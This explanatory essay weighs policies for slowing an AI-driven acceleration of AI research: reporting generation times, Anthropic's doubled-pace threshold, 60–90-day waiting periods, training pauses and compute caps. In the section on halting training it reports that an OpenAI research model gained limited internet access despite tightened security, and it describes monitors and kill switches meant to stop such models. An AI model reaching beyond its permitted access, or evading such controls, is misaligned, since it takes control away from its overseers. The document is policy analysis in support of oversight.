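If research also speeds up during the review, the reviewers fall further behind. They can keep up by working faster or by making the company wait. Making the company wait is more reliable because it works even if nobody knows how fast research will move next month.

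### What companies could report

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper in which Chan and colleagues call for governments to place auditors inside leading AI companies. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Reporting on those decisions matters because people could lose control of research if AI chose which experiments to run, even if companies still employed many researchers.

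Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times, or how long each round of self-improvement takes. Suppose two companies both double their pace of progress, one by making larger improvements in each round and the other by completing rounds twice as often. The first may still be able to speed up a great deal by shortening its rounds, while the second has already used some of that potential. Generation times also show how quickly oversight has to work. If rounds shrink from six months to six weeks, two generations will pass during a 90-day review.

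Companies could report how long each model generation takes without revealing their methods. According to Brinsa, some of the most useful information METR had when it assessed Anthropic was the date each model became available to most employees. The gaps between those dates give a rough idea of how long a generation takes, and the dates cover models that the public never sees.

At present, such information reaches the public slowly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August edition covered February to July, so some of its information was six months old. METR's review of the section on automated research judged models from 15 July, but METR published it on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice the old pace, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months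 did before.

The reports have also had gaps. METR found that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer very useful because its models had reached the top of the scale. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

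Evaluators who work inside a company could see new results within days. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring them at every leading company.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Good information does little good if people spend months arguing about what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. People can save time by agreeing in advance on a threshold and on what will happen when AI crosses it.

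Several companies have adopted such thresholds. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it, and if it reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for the speed of progress. Cotra explains that a version in force since July 2026 has two conditions:

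1. Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version stated this with less confidence. METR found that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

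In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That same week, METR said the July models had plausibly crossed it already, and Cotra argued that Anthropic had crossed it by the time of METR's assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

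The delay probably did no harm, because METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it shows how hard it is to apply an exact threshold to something that nobody can measure exactly. If the best estimate of the speed-up is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that waits until its best estimate reaches 2 would still do nothing. If it had promised to act once the chance of being above 2 reached 10%, it would have acted when its estimate was about 1.6.

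The words "or expects" allow a company to act before the acceleration happens, but they also bring back the need for a forecast, even if it covers only the next few models. Two people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold in August if they expected different things from its next model.

Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the company had replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but a company that can rewrite its own threshold can also change what counts as crossing it. Thresholds for the speed of research would be more trustworthy if companies had to act when crossing was merely plausible, and if someone outside the company judged whether it was.

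### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the power to block dangerous training or releases.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

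Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that Fermi's team used to regulate their reactor. But research continues during the wait, because the company can still use its previous model. Suppose each new model takes 12 units of research to develop, and the first five models let the company do 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 units a month. The table shows how long each round takes with no wait, and with a two-month wait for every model after the first.

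| Model available at the start | Time to develop the next, no wait | With a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4 months | 4.7 months |
| Third | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Fourth | 2 months | 2.7 months |
| Fifth | 1 month | 2 months |
| **Total** | **16 months** | **18.8 months** |

Four two-month waits add less than three months in total. They add the most at the end, when the company finishes the job with the fourth model, although the fifth could have finished it in a month.

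Two sets of forecasters have estimated the effect of real waiting periods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates for AI that could replace the best AI researchers and for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

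| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait (60–90 days in the first two rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3½ to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also says that his are very uncertain. In a simpler calculation, Häggström found that if six more generations lead to AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits.

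These delays are all much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

A fixed wait covers more progress as research gets faster, so nobody has to forecast the speed-up to set it. If the wait applied to every improvement, it would also rule out a singularity, because each cycle of improvement would take at least as long as the wait. Progress could still be very fast, and a company might evade the wait by improving tools and scaffolding that the rule didn't cover.

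A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. If a gain of 10 points triggers the rule and each new version gains 4, the third version triggers it. The company would start the wait by registering an exact fingerprint of each version with an auditor. It could keep training the model during the wait but could use it only for safety testing. The proposal allows this training because, if it were banned, companies would submit fewer versions for testing and unused improvements would build up.

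### Halting and delaying training

A waiting period restricts how a company uses a model that already exists. Companies have also begun to interrupt training itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for a longer period, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

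According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains these models without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This makes the last step of the cycle extremely fast, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order. If noticing takes a day and deciding takes a week, cutting the last step from an hour to 35 seconds makes almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors can stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that problem. People still have to interpret less obvious problems.

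Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

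The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so by January it will have better methods to put into the new model. It could also use the freed computing power for other work. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs.

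The six-week delay slows the whole field by only two or three days, but its main purpose was to finish safety work before the new model existed. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile despite slowing the field so little. Outsiders would need to know what the company did in those weeks to tell whether the delay succeeded.

Lifland prefers to slow AI research more directly, by capping the compute that companies use for it. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, which current methods can't do reliably. Once AI does the research, both the experiments and the AI researchers run on chips. In the constant-elasticity function, halving the compute for experiments and for AI researchers cuts the pace of research in half, however easily one can replace the other. But better software gets more out of the same chips, so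 regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

### Rivals, incumbents and secrecy

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will continue. Amodei says that a six-week delay is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore wants rules that bind all of them. He also argues that America's lead over China, rarely more than 6 to 12 months, leaves room for reasonable precautions. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed a coordinated pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

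Whether a company should stop alone depends partly on how its rivals would respond. One of StanislavKrym's commenters suggests that the chance of a good outcome might be 80% if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. On those figures, stopping alone would lower the chance from 80% to 60% if it changed nothing else. But suppose Anthropic's example could persuade everyone to slow down, and that this would raise the chance to 90%. Stopping would then be better if the chance of persuading them was more than two-thirds. Häggström rejects this kind of bargaining, and thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

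Rules for American companies can gain only as much time as the country's lead allows. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting China win. Chan and colleagues want governments to work now on ways to verify such an agreement, since they may not have time once an explosion begins.

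Another objection is that regulation favours companies that are already large. Detailed risk assessments cost a small company about as much as they cost a large one, and a company that helps to write the rules can write them to suit itself, a practice known as regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

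The objection is weaker against a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, which mainly restricts the leader and gives smaller companies time to catch up. Amodei also opposes a federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules, both of which an incumbent seeking protection would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both. The objection is stronger against the power to block a model, which is easier to abuse, so Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for using it.

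Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the companies control the evidence. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information and redact what METR published. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

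McCandlish's concern is reasonable, since publishing a list of the most effective research methods could speed up the explosion that regulators were trying to slow. But that justifies keeping the methods from rivals, not from regulators. Companies could publish simple figures, such as the length of a generation and the share of research that AI does, and evaluators with a legal right of access could check the rest in confidence. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, so it would help to have more than one team and to protect their access if they published unwelcome conclusions.

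### Smooth acceleration or a jump

Some of these measures depend on gradual change, while others would be most useful after a jump.

| Measure | Smooth acceleration | Jump from one model to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on the pace of research | Give warning if they are frequent | Show the jump afterwards |
| Threshold for the pace of research | Gives warning if it is low enough | AI may pass it in a single step |
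| Waiting period | Delays progress by less than the total wait | Delays the new model's effect by most of the wait |
| Tests before wider use | Find problems in small steps | Essential, but the tests may be out of date |
| Isolated training and a way to halt it | Useful | Essential |
| Cap on research compute | Slows each round | Limits how far a new method can grow |

Suppose the speed-up in research from AI rises gradually from 1.3 to 1.9 over a year. A government that receives monthly reports has plenty of time to act before the speed-up reaches 2. If a single new model raises it from 1.3 to 3, the next report arrives too late. The company could still catch the change by testing the model before anyone uses it for research.

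A waiting period slows research more after a jump in capability, because the previous model is a poor substitute for the new one. In the earlier example, the second model allowed 3 units of research a month, and the wait delayed the third model by about three weeks. If the second model had allowed 12 units a month, the delay would have been seven weeks. Evaluators would also have two months to study the unfamiliar system while research continued with the previous model.

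But a jump can happen during training, before any review or waiting period begins. Developers therefore have to isolate the system, secure its weights and be able to halt the job beforehand, and these safeguards have to hold against a system more capable than any they were tested on. OpenAI's September incident is a reason for caution, because the model got some internet access even though the company had tightened security in August.

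A cap on research compute could reduce the size of a jump in AI capabilities by stopping a company from suddenly giving a promising method a hundred times as many chips. It could also make a later jump larger, if companies kept buying chips for other purposes and moved them all into research when the cap ended. Regulators could avoid this by raising the cap in small steps and testing the new models after each step.
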